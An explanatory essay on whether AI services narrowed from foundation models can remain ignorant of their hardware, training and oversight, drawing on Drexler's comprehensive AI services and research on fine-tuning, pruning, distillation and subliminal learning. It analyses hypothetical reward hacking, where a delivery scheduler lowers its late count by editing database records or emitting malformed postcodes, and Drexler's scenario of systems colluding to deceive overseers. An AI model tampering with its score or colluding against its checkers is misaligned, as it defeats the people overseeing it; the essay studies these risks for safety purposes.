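# Whether AI services built on general foundation models can stay ignorant of their substrate

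## AI services, foundation models and what counts as the substrate

An AI service is a system that delivers a bounded result for a given task, using bounded resources and time. Examples include a program that translates a letter and one that plans a day's delivery routes. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) proposed that advanced AI could consist of many such services, including services that develop new ones, instead of a single general agent with open-ended goals. He called this arrangement comprehensive AI services. The safety argument for it is that a system cannot make plans about the computer it runs on, the training that produced it or the people who check its work if it has no information about them. A translator has no obvious need for such information, and Drexler expects pressure for efficiency to remove much of what a task does not require.

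Most AI services are now built from general models. Developers take a model that has already learned from a vast range of text, including a good deal about computers and AI, and narrow it to a particular task. A service's substrate is everything it consists of and depends on. It is much less clear whether such a service can stay ignorant of its substrate than whether a route planner built from scratch can. The answer also depends on what "ignorant" means.

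### From a general model to a service

For Drexler, a service is a task that a system performs for a client. The client may be a person or another program; in a self-driving car, the part that recognises pedestrians serves the part that steers. His standard example is translation, which turns one text into another, one episode at a time. He limits a service's task and resources, but not how much the system knows. Drexler thinks a translator would work better with a deep knowledge of psychology, history and geophysics, and would still only translate.

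The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), which applies it to any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The paper uses the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished by itself and serves as the common basis for many task-specific models. It need not be a language model. It is harder to say how broad the data must be, but *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a paper on rules for the most capable models, suggests counting data as broad if it covers many economically or strategically useful tasks. A large web crawl meets that standard, but a collection of weather data does not. A forecasting model trained only on weather data can be a good AI service without knowing anything about AI companies, and such ignorance becomes difficult to maintain when a model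 is trained on a web crawl.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, describes in order the stages of building a service on a foundation model. The model is a neural network, a mesh of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength, and training adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. For text, the model usually has to predict a missing word or the next one. The answers are already in the text, so nobody has to label it. A model gets better at predicting words across the whole web by picking up facts about the subjects people write about there, and nobody chooses those facts with a later delivery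 service in mind.

Developers then refine the model through post-training. They may use supervised fine-tuning, which continues training on examples from one field, such as radiological images. They may also use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward can be based on human preferences, or on an automatic check where an answer is plainly right or wrong, as in mathematics.

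After post-training, developers build the model into a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan over several steps and use tools. The system is then deployed, often by a company other than the model's developer, for example as a customer-service chatbot. Developers continue to collect feedback and make changes after release.

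Narrowing turns a foundation model into a service for one task. It can take only a prompt, a written instruction supplied with the input. GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, performed passably on many tasks from a description alone, without explicit training on them. More involved methods are fine-tuning, adapters (small sets of added weights that developers train while leaving the original ones unchanged) and distillation, which trains a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. Bommasani and colleagues warned that every adapted model inherits the defects of its foundation model. They had biases and hidden failures in mind, but an adapted model could also inherit knowledge that its task does not require.

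### The four layers of the substrate

The substrate of a service has four layers, and each holds facts that the service might or might not know.

- Hardware is the chips, memory and power supply. A language model typically runs on graphics processing units or similar chips, which do very many simple calculations at once.
- Software and weights are the program, the numbers that training produced and the code around them. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so the same model can run in many places at the same time.
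- The training process covers the data, the scoring and whoever or whatever did the scoring. For many models, people compared outputs and training moved the weights towards the ones they preferred.
- Deployment with its oversight covers where the service runs, who uses it, and who or what checks it. A filter may read each answer before the customer does.

Some of these facts are much easier to find than others. Any large crawl of the web will contain pages about graphics chips, but details about specific systems are scarcer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how developers build, safeguard and deploy most of the advanced models. A filter that a customer installed last week is not in any training data. Pretraining is therefore likely to supply plenty of information about the kind of system a service is, but little about the specific system.

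A delivery service deals with parcels, streets and customers, all of which lie outside its substrate. The boundary is less clear for a service that schedules repairs in a data centre. Its task concerns hardware, perhaps including the machines it runs on, so it cannot be completely ignorant of the hardware layer.

### Three grades of knowledge

A woman reads on a notice board that a grey van with a certain number plate is about to be towed. A minute later she realises that the van is hers, and she goes out and moves it. She learned the fact when she read the notice, but it didn't change what she did until she realised that it concerned her.

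The same grades apply to an AI service if "knowing" means only having information that can shape the output, which implies nothing about consciousness. The lowest grade is knowing general facts, such as that language models run on chips, that developers train them, and that people sometimes check their answers. The next is self-location, where the service goes from knowing facts about a kind of system to treating itself as one ("I am such a model"). The last is use, where the fact changes what the service outputs. Researchers use the term "situational awareness" for a system's knowledge of what it is and of its present circumstances, together with the ability to act on that knowledge.

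A service does not always acquire the grades in that order. A coding service that writes fast programs for a customer's graphics chips routinely uses facts about chips, and it can do so without connecting those chips to the ones it runs on. A translation service may tell a customer who asks that it is an AI model, and then translate exactly as it would have otherwise. That reply is weak evidence of self-location, because post-training can instil it as a stock phrase. A serious test has to check whether facts about the model carry over into its behaviour.

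"Ignorant of its substrate" can mean that a service lacks the general facts, that it has them but does not apply them to itself, or that it applies them to itself but its work stays the same. The first condition is the strongest and, for anything that began as a foundation model, the least likely. The third is the hardest to verify, because a fact may make no difference over a thousand requests and then matter in the next.

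A self-model is information inside a system that represents the system itself and can guide its outputs. A system can store a lot of text about language models without having a self-model, if nothing connects the text to the system itself. A self-model can be as small as one number. For example, a route planner might store an estimate that it needs 40 seconds to plan 200 stops, and use it to start earlier on busy days. An engineer could have typed that number in by hand, and it is probably harmless, so the contents of a self-model matter more for safety than whether a system has one.

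### A scheduler and its score

Suppose a parcel company trains a scheduler to reduce late deliveries. Vans drive the routes it proposes, and each evening a program counts the parcels that a database lists as late. Training then adjusts the scheduler's weights to favour routes like those that had low counts. The company wants parcels delivered on time, but training depends only on the count, which also falls if something deletes records of late parcels or pushes back the promised delivery times.

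To plan the second sort of improvement, the scheduler would have to represent the table, an action that alters it, and the lower count that would follow. A scheduler that represents only streets, vans, parcels and clock times cannot form such a plan, because a plan can include only steps that the planner represents. However long it searches and however good it gets at routing, none of its candidate plans will alter the table. The database is part of the substrate here because the training process takes its score from it, and ignorance of the database is enough to rule out deliberate tampering.

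By contrast, a scheduler that developers have narrowed from a foundation model draws on web text that explains how databases work and describes how people meet targets by altering the figures. The remaining protection depends on how the system receives the late count. If the company's prompt tells it to minimise the late count in a named table, general facts about tables are enough to form a plan to lower the count by editing the table. The scheduler doesn't need to represent itself as a model or as something that was trained. If the count is used only as a score outside the prompt, the system must first infer that the score exists and applies to its own outputs, which requires self-location. Limiting permissions is a separate safeguard, since a scheduler that can only return a list of stops cannot edit a table, whatever information it has. However, the company may have good reason to let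 it write to the database, for instance to log a change of route.

Trial and error can reach similar results without planning. Adrian Thompson (1997), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, configured 100 logic cells in the corner of a reprogrammable chip using a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate designs and breeds the next generation from the better ones, with random changes. Each generation had 50 candidates, each a string of 1,800 bits, scored only on how far the output voltage differed between a 1 kHz tone and a 10 kHz one. The circuit had no clock, and each cell reacted in a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times too fast to time the tones directly. After some 4,100 generations, the best design separated the tones without visible error. Only 32 cells affected its performance. A few of those had no wired path to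 the output, yet performance suffered when Thompson held them at a constant value. He suspected an effect through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. When he moved the population to another patch of the same chip, the design that had been best lost about 7% of its score, and evolution took another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

In a later experiment, circuits could score well without meeting the aim, as might also happen with the late count. *The evolved radio* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for circuits of ten transistors that would oscillate at 25 kHz. Random circuits almost never oscillate, so the scoring also gave credit for a strong output signal, even if it was noise. Ten of 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers, using the circuit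 board's tracks as an aerial, and the signals held steady for the two milliseconds that the measurement lasted. Some of the working oscillators stopped when a soldering iron on a neighbouring bench was disconnected from the mains. Bird and Layzell concluded that unconstrained search of this kind may exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour".

No circuit in either laboratory contained a model of radio waves or power wiring. The search kept whatever scored well. Neural-network training works differently in detail, but it also reinforces whatever raises the score, regardless of why. Suppose that a malformed postcode in the scheduler's route file makes the database import fail, so the parcel never appears in the table or counts as late. If such postcodes turn up by chance during training, the count of late parcels will drop, and training will make the postcodes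 more common. Keeping the system ignorant of the database doesn't prevent this. Ignorance still matters for tricks that never came up in training, because a system would have to work those out in advance. For the postcodes, the company needs an import program that rejects them and someone who checks the count of late parcels against the parcels themselves.

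## Drexler's case that a task service need not know what it runs on

A scheduler with no information about the database cannot plan to tamper with it. Drexler supplies the premises for a general version of that argument, but in sections of his report that deal with other subjects: optimisation, opaque neural networks, and collusion between AI systems. The premises are:

- If a piece of information never enters a system, in training or in use, then the system's algorithms, state and outputs will lack it too.
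- A component cannot pass on what it lacks, however the parts of a larger system encode their messages to each other.
- When developers optimise a system for a bounded task and charge it for the computing it uses, they tend to squeeze out modelling and planning that the task does not need.
- Developers have ordinary reasons to give each service the information its own task calls for, and to leave out its wider circumstances.

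If a task such as route planning doesn't require facts about the substrate, developers have no reason to supply them. Neighbouring services that lack these facts cannot pass them on, and the pressure to save computing favours removing any that get in. No system can perform a task that requires information it doesn't have, so the service cannot make plans about its substrate.

Drexler offered the first two premises as a partial remedy for opacity. Nobody can read off what the numbers inside a trained network mean, but developers can know roughly what information went into it. He concedes that a system may infer things beyond that information, but only within limits, since no system could work out a Wikipedia article from a knowledge of physics that included no language. His example for optimisation is that a race car can't carry a busload of passengers and a bus can't set a speed record. The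 premise about wider circumstances comes from a list of conditions that make it hard for question-answering systems to collude when they are supposed to check one another.

### What Drexler wrote and what others concluded

In those sections Drexler draws conclusions about competencies, perverse plans and collusion, but he does not discuss self-models. Section 5 of the report, on the habit of picturing AI as a mind, would have been a natural place to discuss them. It lists assumptions that people carry over from biology, such as that an AI system exists continuously, learns from its own experience and pursues goals in the world, but the list doesn't include having a self-model. Section 7, on training agents in human-like environments, doesn't discuss self-models either. It comes closest when it suggests that developers could use a risky general system to build compact ones without the information,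 competencies and goals of a dangerous agent.

Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, drew the bolder conclusion without citing Drexler. He proposed a system that learns to predict data about the world but has no concept of "me", and he argued that manipulation and self-preservation would be impossible for it. Such a system could still know a great deal about AI. If it ran on a supercomputer in Mexico, it might have read news stories about a research project on that machine, but it would not connect the project with itself. Byrnes therefore allows the system to know the facts about its substrate, as long as it does not recognize that they apply to itself. He called the piece preliminary brainstorming. One commenter agreed that such a system would probably be safe, but thought that nobody knew how to build one or how to tell in advance whether a given system would turn out that way.

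In *Book Review*, a widely discussed summary of Drexler's report, Alexander (2019) emphasized that a superintelligent translator wouldn't want to take over the world, or even to become a better translator. A system could lack those goals and still know exactly what it is, so this point doesn't support the claim that services will be ignorant of what they run on.

### Translation, with unlimited knowledge

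Translation, Drexler's favourite example, also fits the ignorance argument poorly, because he sets no limit on what a translator may know. In section 21 he predicts strong incentives to give translators broader and deeper knowledge as they improve.

Drexler found the beginnings of this in Google's systems of the time. Google had trained its neural translator on tens of millions of sentence pairs. Its researchers then trained a single network on 12 language pairs, with little change to the design. The network had 278 million weights, no more than the version for one pair, and performed reasonably close to the best single-pair models. Inside it, sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns of numbers whatever their language, while sentences with different meanings produced clearly different patterns. Drexler took this as a sign that the network represented meaning largely independently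 of language. A later design, with up to 137 billion weights, divided the work among many specialised sub-networks. He thought that similar hierarchies of specialised networks might eventually learn history, molecular biology and mathematics.

None of this widened the translation task. It needed no formal definition to stay narrow, because the training data, scoring and resource limits implied one. Drexler left open how many other tasks could be kept narrow this way.

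A translator with that much knowledge will have general facts about chips and AI training. The first premise then gives no protection, because the information did enter the system. In Section 21, safety depends instead on task focus, meaning that training for translation makes the system use its knowledge only for translation. Drexler treats limits on knowledge and task-focused training as separate ways to restrict what a system can do. A developer can use both for a theorem prover, but only task focus for a general translator.

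The first premise supports Drexler's case most strongly when developers train a model from scratch on narrow data. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, says the report gave the impression that each task in the economy would have a new model of this kind. The essay allows that Drexler may not have intended this, but criticises him for neglecting foundation models. He returned to the subject in 2023 in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, this time considering large language models.

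### The first premise as an inequality

The claim that absent information stays absent has an exact counterpart in information theory. Let *S* stand for the facts about the substrate, *X* for everything that enters the system as input during training and use, and *M* for the resulting model, including any memory it keeps. The mutual information *I*(*A*;*B*) is the number of bits by which learning *B* reduces one's uncertainty about *A*, on average. It is zero if the two are unrelated. If the substrate can influence the model only through the inputs, then

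*I*(*S*;*M*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*X*).

This is the data-processing inequality. To prove it, take the information that *X* and *M* together hold about *S*, and count it in two orders, starting with *X* or starting with *M*:

*I*(*S*;*X*) + *I*(*S*;*M*|*X*) = *I*(*S*;*M*) + *I*(*S*;*X*|*M*).

The vertical bar means "given", so *I*(*S*;*M*|*X*) is the information the model adds about the substrate once all the inputs are known. If the substrate affects the model only through the inputs, this term is zero. The last term cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

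If a parcel company picks one of eight kinds of chip at random to run its scheduler, specifying the kind takes three bits. If the scheduler's inputs are maps and parcel lists that would be the same on any chip, *I*(*S*;*X*) is zero and the scheduler has no information about which chip it runs on. If the company also feeds in the time each earlier plan took to compute, and these times reveal only whether the chip is one of the four faster kinds or the four slower ones, *I*(*S*;*X*) is one bit. The scheduler may then be able to narrow the possibilities to four kinds, but greater intelligence would not let it narrow them further. Drexler needs such a limit because he means his argument to cover superintelligent services as well as ordinary ones.

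The inequality doesn't limit what a system can work out about facts that could not have been otherwise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, explain that in the classical theory information comes only from random variables, so something that isn't random contains none. A theorem about what computers can calculate therefore contains zero bits in that theory, but a system may be able to derive it from axioms.

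Drexler's earlier paper *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) proposed using AI to compress a capable system into the smallest one that could still learn, then teaching copies of it one specialty each while checking everything that went in, which he called "knowledge metering". The compressed learner would lose contingent facts, such as vocabulary or the history of a field, but he expected it to keep, at least implicitly, some knowledge of the formal sciences, including computer science. It might therefore hold general truths about computation without knowing who made its chips or who reads its answers. That ignorance is probably enough for safety, because a specific plan aimed at the outside world has to contain contingent facts.

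### How much the inputs reveal

The inequality limits what a model can learn, but for a model trained on a web crawl that limit is very high. A system is sure to stay ignorant of a contingent fact only if its inputs contain neither the fact nor good clues to it. Drexler gives the example of a learner that has never met any language and so cannot guess whether its dictionary should be Chinese, English, Klingon or Chicomuceltec. But a web crawl consists largely of informal knowledge about the world, and Drexler admitted that it may be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from samples of such knowledge.

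Drexler noted that in some fields the tasks themselves also carry information about seemingly unrelated parts of the outside world. A year of delivery requests might reveal a good deal about the company that sends them. He proposed starting every task from the same saved state, so that the system carries nothing over from one task to the next. This limits how much information accumulates, but the system can still learn from a single request, and the method rules out services that are useful because they remember their customers.

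Alexander raised the problem of tasks with few past examples, such as planning a defence against a nuclear attack. People handle these with common sense built up across thousands of subjects. Drexler agrees that some services will need knowledge from many fields, but still calls them services. Perhaps they are, but their developers can't keep *X* narrow.

The quantity *I*(*S*;*X*) is an upper bound that includes everything a reader with unlimited computing power could extract from the inputs, and a model can have far less usable information than that. Suppose the training data contain a long, encrypted maintenance log for the machines that run the service, but not the key. A reader with unlimited computing power could try every key and keep the one that produced sensible text, so the log counts almost in full, although no real system could read it.

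The gap can also close without any new data. Finzi and colleagues argue that learners with limited computing power can gain usable structure through computation, which classical measures do not count. AlphaZero, a game-playing system, used no human games. It started from rules that are simple to describe, played against itself and reached superhuman strength, yet by the classical measures it learned almost nothing. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a bounded learner can extract from data. Because it measures only the amount, it cannot distinguish structure about chips from structure about chess. If computation can add usable structure, a weak model's failure to work out some fact about its substrate does not show that a stronger one, trained on the same data, would also fail.

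In a footnote to his discussion of collusion, Drexler considers the extreme version of this worry, in which generally superintelligent systems infer extensive knowledge of the world from very little information, deduce that other systems like themselves exist, and coordinate with them to deceive people. He grants that systems could have such powers, but replies that they would also correctly deduce that there are superintelligent systems unlike themselves, some of them acting as hostile judges and competitors, and would see that colluding to deceive people is risky or infeasible.

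The reply supports his case against collusion, but it no longer relies on the systems being ignorant. The systems it describes know a great deal about their overseers, and that knowledge deters them. The argument doesn't apply to a service that works without critics. It also depends on the critics being different, and Drexler lists shared histories and objectives among the conditions that make collusion easier. If the service and its critics all began as the same foundation model, they share most of their history.

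### Influences that bypass the inputs

The inequality holds only if the substrate affects the model through *X* alone. If it has some other way in, the accounting above gives a weaker bound:

*I*(*S*;*M*) ≤ *I*(*S*;*X*) + *I*(*S*;*M*|*X*).

The extra term is the information that reached the model by routes other than its input, and it is rarely zero. Thompson's evolved circuit, for example, held information about its hardware that it never received as input, and it worked less well on another part of the same chip.

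Neural-network training has similar routes. Developers choose the network's size, the precision of its numbers and the rule that adjusts its weights, and all of these leave traces in the result. The score matters more, because every adjustment to the weights depends on the scoring program, even though that program may never appear in anything the model reads. Counting the scores as inputs, which Drexler's wording about training perhaps allows, restores the original inequality, but *X* then includes a long record of how the scoring program behaves.

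Hardware can also alter the computation itself, as when a memory fault flips a bit. Byrnes mentions that information about the physical machine may leak into a system's model of the world through race conditions, which are bugs in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first. A commenter added that graphics processors aren't deterministic. When many of them add numbers in parallel, the order, and therefore the rounding, can vary from run to run.

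These leaks matter if someone wants to prove ignorance, but I(*S*;*M*) can be well above zero even when the model doesn't know its substrate in any useful sense. An engineer might identify the chip from the pattern of rounding errors in the weights, even though nothing in the model connects those errors to chips or uses them to choose an output. Rounding noise also carries very little information about who checks the answers. The score is the exception, because training makes the model's behaviour depend on it.

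### When a self-model improves the score

The argument from optimisation doesn't depend on keeping information from the system. If a self-model is wasted effort, training under tight resource limits should remove it, wherever it came from. But Drexler's claim is narrower than the comparison with race cars suggests. He expects that a well-optimised system may do things its developers don't know about, but nothing "both costly and irrelevant to external objectives". A self-model could therefore remain if it used few resources or helped with the task.

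A translation system that could also steer a car would need a lot of extra capacity, so removing that ability would save the developer money. But a stored link between "language models" and the system itself might take up a tiny share of a network with billions of weights, and removing it would save almost nothing. Drexler suggests that developers could set the charge for computing above its market price to shape what a system contains. A higher charge would still mostly discourage large capabilities and have little effect on a fact that takes up so little space.

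Whether a self-model helps depends on the task. It doesn't help with translation, because the best translation of a sentence is the same whatever machine produces it. But a service that refers difficult cases to a person needs some way to represent which cases it gets wrong. A self-driving car has to represent its own width and braking distance, though this self-model can leave out the chips that steer it.

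Services whose outputs change their later inputs have a stronger reason to model themselves. If an investment adviser has many clients, its recommendations move prices, and it will predict those prices badly unless it allows for its own influence. A commenter on *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* objected to Byrnes that knowing you affect the world often helps you predict it. Commenters on Alexander's review made similar points. One held that a tool must refer to itself in any field where its output changes the data it will receive. Another expected the problem to appear first in financial trading, where models already learn continuously while in use. Neither showed that a system with a self-model must acquire goals of its own, and a third objected that self-reference doesn't automatically produce them. For these tasks, though, optimisation would strengthen a self-model rather than remove it.

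Optimisation also keeps whatever raises the score, even if the designers would call it off-task. If people rate the translations, modelling the raters' tastes will raise the ratings, and the raters are part of the training process. Drexler proposes that some services model human judgement by predicting what people would approve of, as a check on other services' plans. His list of tasks for advanced AI also includes developing, testing, monitoring and upgrading AI systems. Services that do this work need general facts about software and training, including facts about their own kind of system, although they may not need to apply them to themselves.

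A developer who wants to remove a small self-model must therefore find it and target it directly. Drexler describes a possible test in which developers train a second network to extract a particular kind of information from the first network's internal state. If the second network succeeds, the information is there, and if it fails, the information is probably missing, provided that nothing in the first network hides it.

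## What narrowing a general model leaves in place

Developers usually narrow a foundation model to improve its performance or lower its cost on one task, and rarely to remove knowledge. Whether the model loses any knowledge depends mostly on what the method does to the weights.

### Prompts and adapters

A system prompt, which the operator places ahead of every request, doesn't change the model's weights. If a parcel company prompts a general model to discuss only deliveries, the model still has everything it learned about chips and AI training, and a different prompt may bring it out.

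The prompt does change the model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it handles a particular input. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measured this change for prompts that gave a model a preference, such as a love of cats. They subtracted the average activations with a neutral prompt from the average with the preference prompt, which gave a list of numbers called a steering vector. For many of the preferences, adding this vector to the activations reproduced much of the prompt's effect. A task instruction is more complicated than a fondness for cats, but like the preference prompt, it works only while it is in the input.

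A prompt can also add knowledge of the substrate, for instance by naming the company that runs the service, or it can direct the model away from that knowledge. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (Google Translate Research Team, 2026) recommends a prompt that addresses its translation model as a professional translator.

Adapters also leave the original weights unchanged. In LoRA, a common type, training produces a small correction *BA* to a weight matrix *W*, and the network computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, *B* might have eight columns and *A* eight rows. The correction then takes 65,536 numbers, compared with almost 17 million in *W*. With the adapter attached, a delivery service may answer questions about computer chips badly or not at all, but removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

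### Fine-tuning and forgetting

Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust every weight, so it could overwrite knowledge that the task doesn't use. Networks often get worse at old tasks as they learn new ones, but a worse score doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone.

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied small models whose abilities they knew exactly, because they had compiled the models from a program or trained them on an artificial grammar. In one test they fine-tuned a model that could count one letter in a string to count another. If the new letter always appeared, say, three more times than the old one, the model could go on counting the old letter and add three. Fine-tuning typically added a thin layer of this sort, which they called a wrapper, over the original ability. Pruning a few weights or neurons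 could remove the wrapper, and a few steps of training on suitable data revived the old ability.

A later paper, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), examined how long the covered ability survives. The researchers trained models on a grammar in which each symbol could expand in several interchangeable ways, like synonyms, then fine-tuned them on text that used only half of the synonyms. The models soon produced almost none of the other half. Yet when a missing synonym appeared in the input, they still represented it like its equivalents and used it correctly to predict what came next. That ability faded only after orders of magnitude more training.

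Luo and colleagues traced the two losses to different causes. The data pushed the models to stop producing the synonyms, while accumulated noise wore away the underlying representations. Their optimiser, the rule that turns errors into weight changes, makes each step roughly as large as a chosen learning rate *η*. If the data keep pushing a weight in the same direction, *t* steps move it about *ηt*. Random pushes partly cancel, so they move it about *η*√*t*. Moving a weight a distance *D* therefore takes about *D*/*η* steps under a steady push, but about (*D*/*η*)² under random ones. Cutting the learning rate to a third should make the change in output take three times as long and the loss of the representations nine times as long. Runs at three learning rates fitted this pattern.

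They found a similar separation in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. The model largely stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but for a while after that it could still use a French passage to predict the English that followed. If they brought French back into training during that period, the model recovered it immediately, but if they waited until later, it relearned French much less easily. A model trained on English and Turkish behaved similarly, but in two larger coding models the separation appeared only in some cases.

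Fine-tuning may stop a translation service from producing unprompted text about language models, but the service still has to translate articles about them, so training favors preserving the model's knowledge of the subject.

Facts can also become inaccessible as a group. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a model on biographies of two groups of invented people, with each group's home towns, employers and other details taken from separate lists. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose details all came from the second group's lists. Recall of the first group collapsed, then partly recovered even though the fine-tuning data included none of those biographies, and then slowly declined.

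To explain the collapse, they used a simplified memory in which the subject of fact *i* is a vector

*k*ᵢ = √*α* *μ* + √(1 − *α*) *e*ᵢ.

Here *μ* is a direction common to all the facts, *e*ᵢ is particular to one fact, and *α* sets the size of the common part. The particular parts are nearly at right angles, so any two subjects overlap by about *α*. A training step on a new fact shifts the internal state of an old one in proportion to that overlap, so the states of all the old facts move together towards the new answers. The model starts giving answers from the wrong list, but the differences that distinguish the old facts hardly change.

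The same idea worked on OLMo 2 1B, a language model with roughly a billion weights. After fine-tuning it on new facts, Palit and colleagues took the change in each weight matrix and subtracted its largest direction. This restored most of the old facts that had seemed lost. Subtracting a random direction of the same size had no effect. Individual facts still eroded slowly, and this was the only pretrained model they tried.

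There is also evidence that fine-tuning can do lasting damage to a model's knowledge. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) reports that, among 43 pairs of biological terms and identifiers that a model had right before fine-tuning, those in the fine-tuning set were 90% less likely to degrade than those left out. Since the study counts correct answers, the model may still store some of the pairs it no longer gets right. But a model fine-tuned for a delivery service gets no practice with facts about AI companies, so those facts would be among the more likely to degrade.

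Long fine-tuning on a narrow task might therefore remove a good deal, but developers often work to prevent that. Google built TranslateGemma from Gemma 3, its family of general models. In the first stage of fine-tuning, 30% of the data was general instructions and responses, included to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. In the second stage, one of the scoring models rewarded general abilities such as reasoning. The finished models translated well and could still translate text in photographs, though neither stage included images. The largest did so better than before fine-tuning.

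### Pruning

Pruning, which deletes weights or whole neurons, would be the most direct way to cut out knowledge if each subject had its own neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks on two families of logic puzzles and then removed the neurons that mattered least to one family. Even when they removed as many as they could without hurting performance on that family, a little extra training often restored some performance on the other. In some runs, the two families shared so little that pruning did separate them.

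A penalty on the weights gave a cleaner result. For each neuron, it takes the square root of the sum of its squared weights, and then adds up the results for all neurons:

*R* = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} *θ*ᵢ²),

where *g* runs over the neurons and *θ*ᵢ are the weights attached to each one. This favours solutions in which some neurons have no weight at all. When Michaud and colleagues trained a network on the wanted puzzles with this penalty and then pruned it, they could not recover the unwanted ones at any level of pruning.

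They had less evidence from a real language model. They pruned Llama-3.2-1B to specialise in Python code, and after some further training, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least relevant to Python. The model apparently had no distinct block of non-Python neurons to discard, or at least their method couldn't find one. They did not test what the pruned model retained about other subjects, so a smaller model that writes good Python could still contain a great deal of information about its substrate.

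Even deleting weights can adapt a model with little loss of its earlier abilities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that trains a model only by choosing which weights to set to zero. The method raised scores by as much as 53.2 points. In Llama models of three sizes, it deleted less than 0.05% of the weights and kept accuracy on earlier tasks within a point of the original model's.

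Training a narrow model from scratch might avoid the problem, but some skills may be hard to learn that way. Michaud and colleagues trained networks to determine whether the number of ones among 16 chosen bits was odd or even. Of 40 networks also trained on four-bit pieces of the problem, 27 learned to solve it, while none of the 40 trained only on the full problem did so within two billion examples. The researchers call the task contrived and point out that self-driving cars manage without a broad corpus of text. But where a skill does depend on simpler ones in this way, the broad training has to come before the narrowing.

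### Distillation into a fresh model

Distillation is different because the student need not start with the teacher's weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained two students to match the outputs of a model that had never learned Korean. The first student had previously learned Korean, and the second started from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the teacher. When the researchers then trained them on Korean, the first student learned it far faster, while the second took about as long as the teacher.

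A student trained from scratch can therefore end up without knowledge that the teacher's outputs don't express. Training from scratch takes more resources, though, and Michaud and colleagues cite earlier work in which pretraining the student before distillation substantially improved the results. A student pretrained on the web learns facts about AI from that data, whatever the teacher passes on.

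It can also be hard to see what the teacher passes on. In an experiment that Cloud and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, a teacher with a preference, such as one for owls, generated sequences of numbers. The researchers filtered out any reference to the preference and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on what remained. The student picked up the teacher's preference, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

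van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and looked for its limits. They gave each student 10,000 filtered sequences. In the model Qwen2.5-7B, a student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a student of a neutral teacher. Gemma 3 showed a smaller effect and Ministral almost none. Chess moves carried preferences less well than numbers, and for a few animals the student became less likely to name the teacher's favourite. A simple classifier could barely separate a teacher's numbers from neutral ones, scoring 0.53 where guessing would score 0.5.

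Blank and colleagues' explanation is that the steering vector that makes a teacher favour cats also nudges its choice of numbers in ways unrelated to cats. A student of the same type can fit those numbers better by learning a similar vector, and it acquires the preference as a result. Resetting the student's activations along that direction removed more than half of the acquired preference. If this explanation is right, the effect should not cross between different models, since each represents concepts in its own way.

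Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that subliminal learning does occur between models of different origin, but much more weakly. They counted the students that were more likely to name the target animal than any student in the control group. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of runs passed this test, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. A different origin gives considerable protection, though some of the gains in that group were large. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found that preferences learned from numbers can also affect a model's behaviour with images, although it tested only simple likings, such as for animals and colours.

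These results weaken Drexler's suggestion that developers can know roughly what information went into a system. The student already had a concept of owls, and training on 10,000 rows of digits changed how it used that concept, even though someone reading the digits would reasonably conclude that they had nothing to do with owls. This is quite different from teaching the student a fact it lacked, such as who checks its answers. A teacher's tendency to treat itself as an AI model seems more likely to transfer this way, though none of these experiments tested that.

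### Google Translate answers questions

Translation is Drexler's model example of an AI service, and Google's translator shows how a general model can be offered through a narrow interface. Engadget's *Google Translate now offers Gemini-assisted translations* reported that Google first let some iPhone users choose between "Fast" translation and an "Advanced" mode that used Gemini, its family of general models. The wider launch came on 12 December 2025. In *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, Yao (2025), a Google vice president, announced text translation "built with Gemini" for the United States and India, between English and nearly 20 languages. The aim was to translate idioms and slang better. Yao did not specify the model or how Google had adapted it. Google Cloud's *compare models*, which covers a product for software developers, lists a translation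 model "powered by Gemini and fine-tuned for translation". The consumer app may use something similar.

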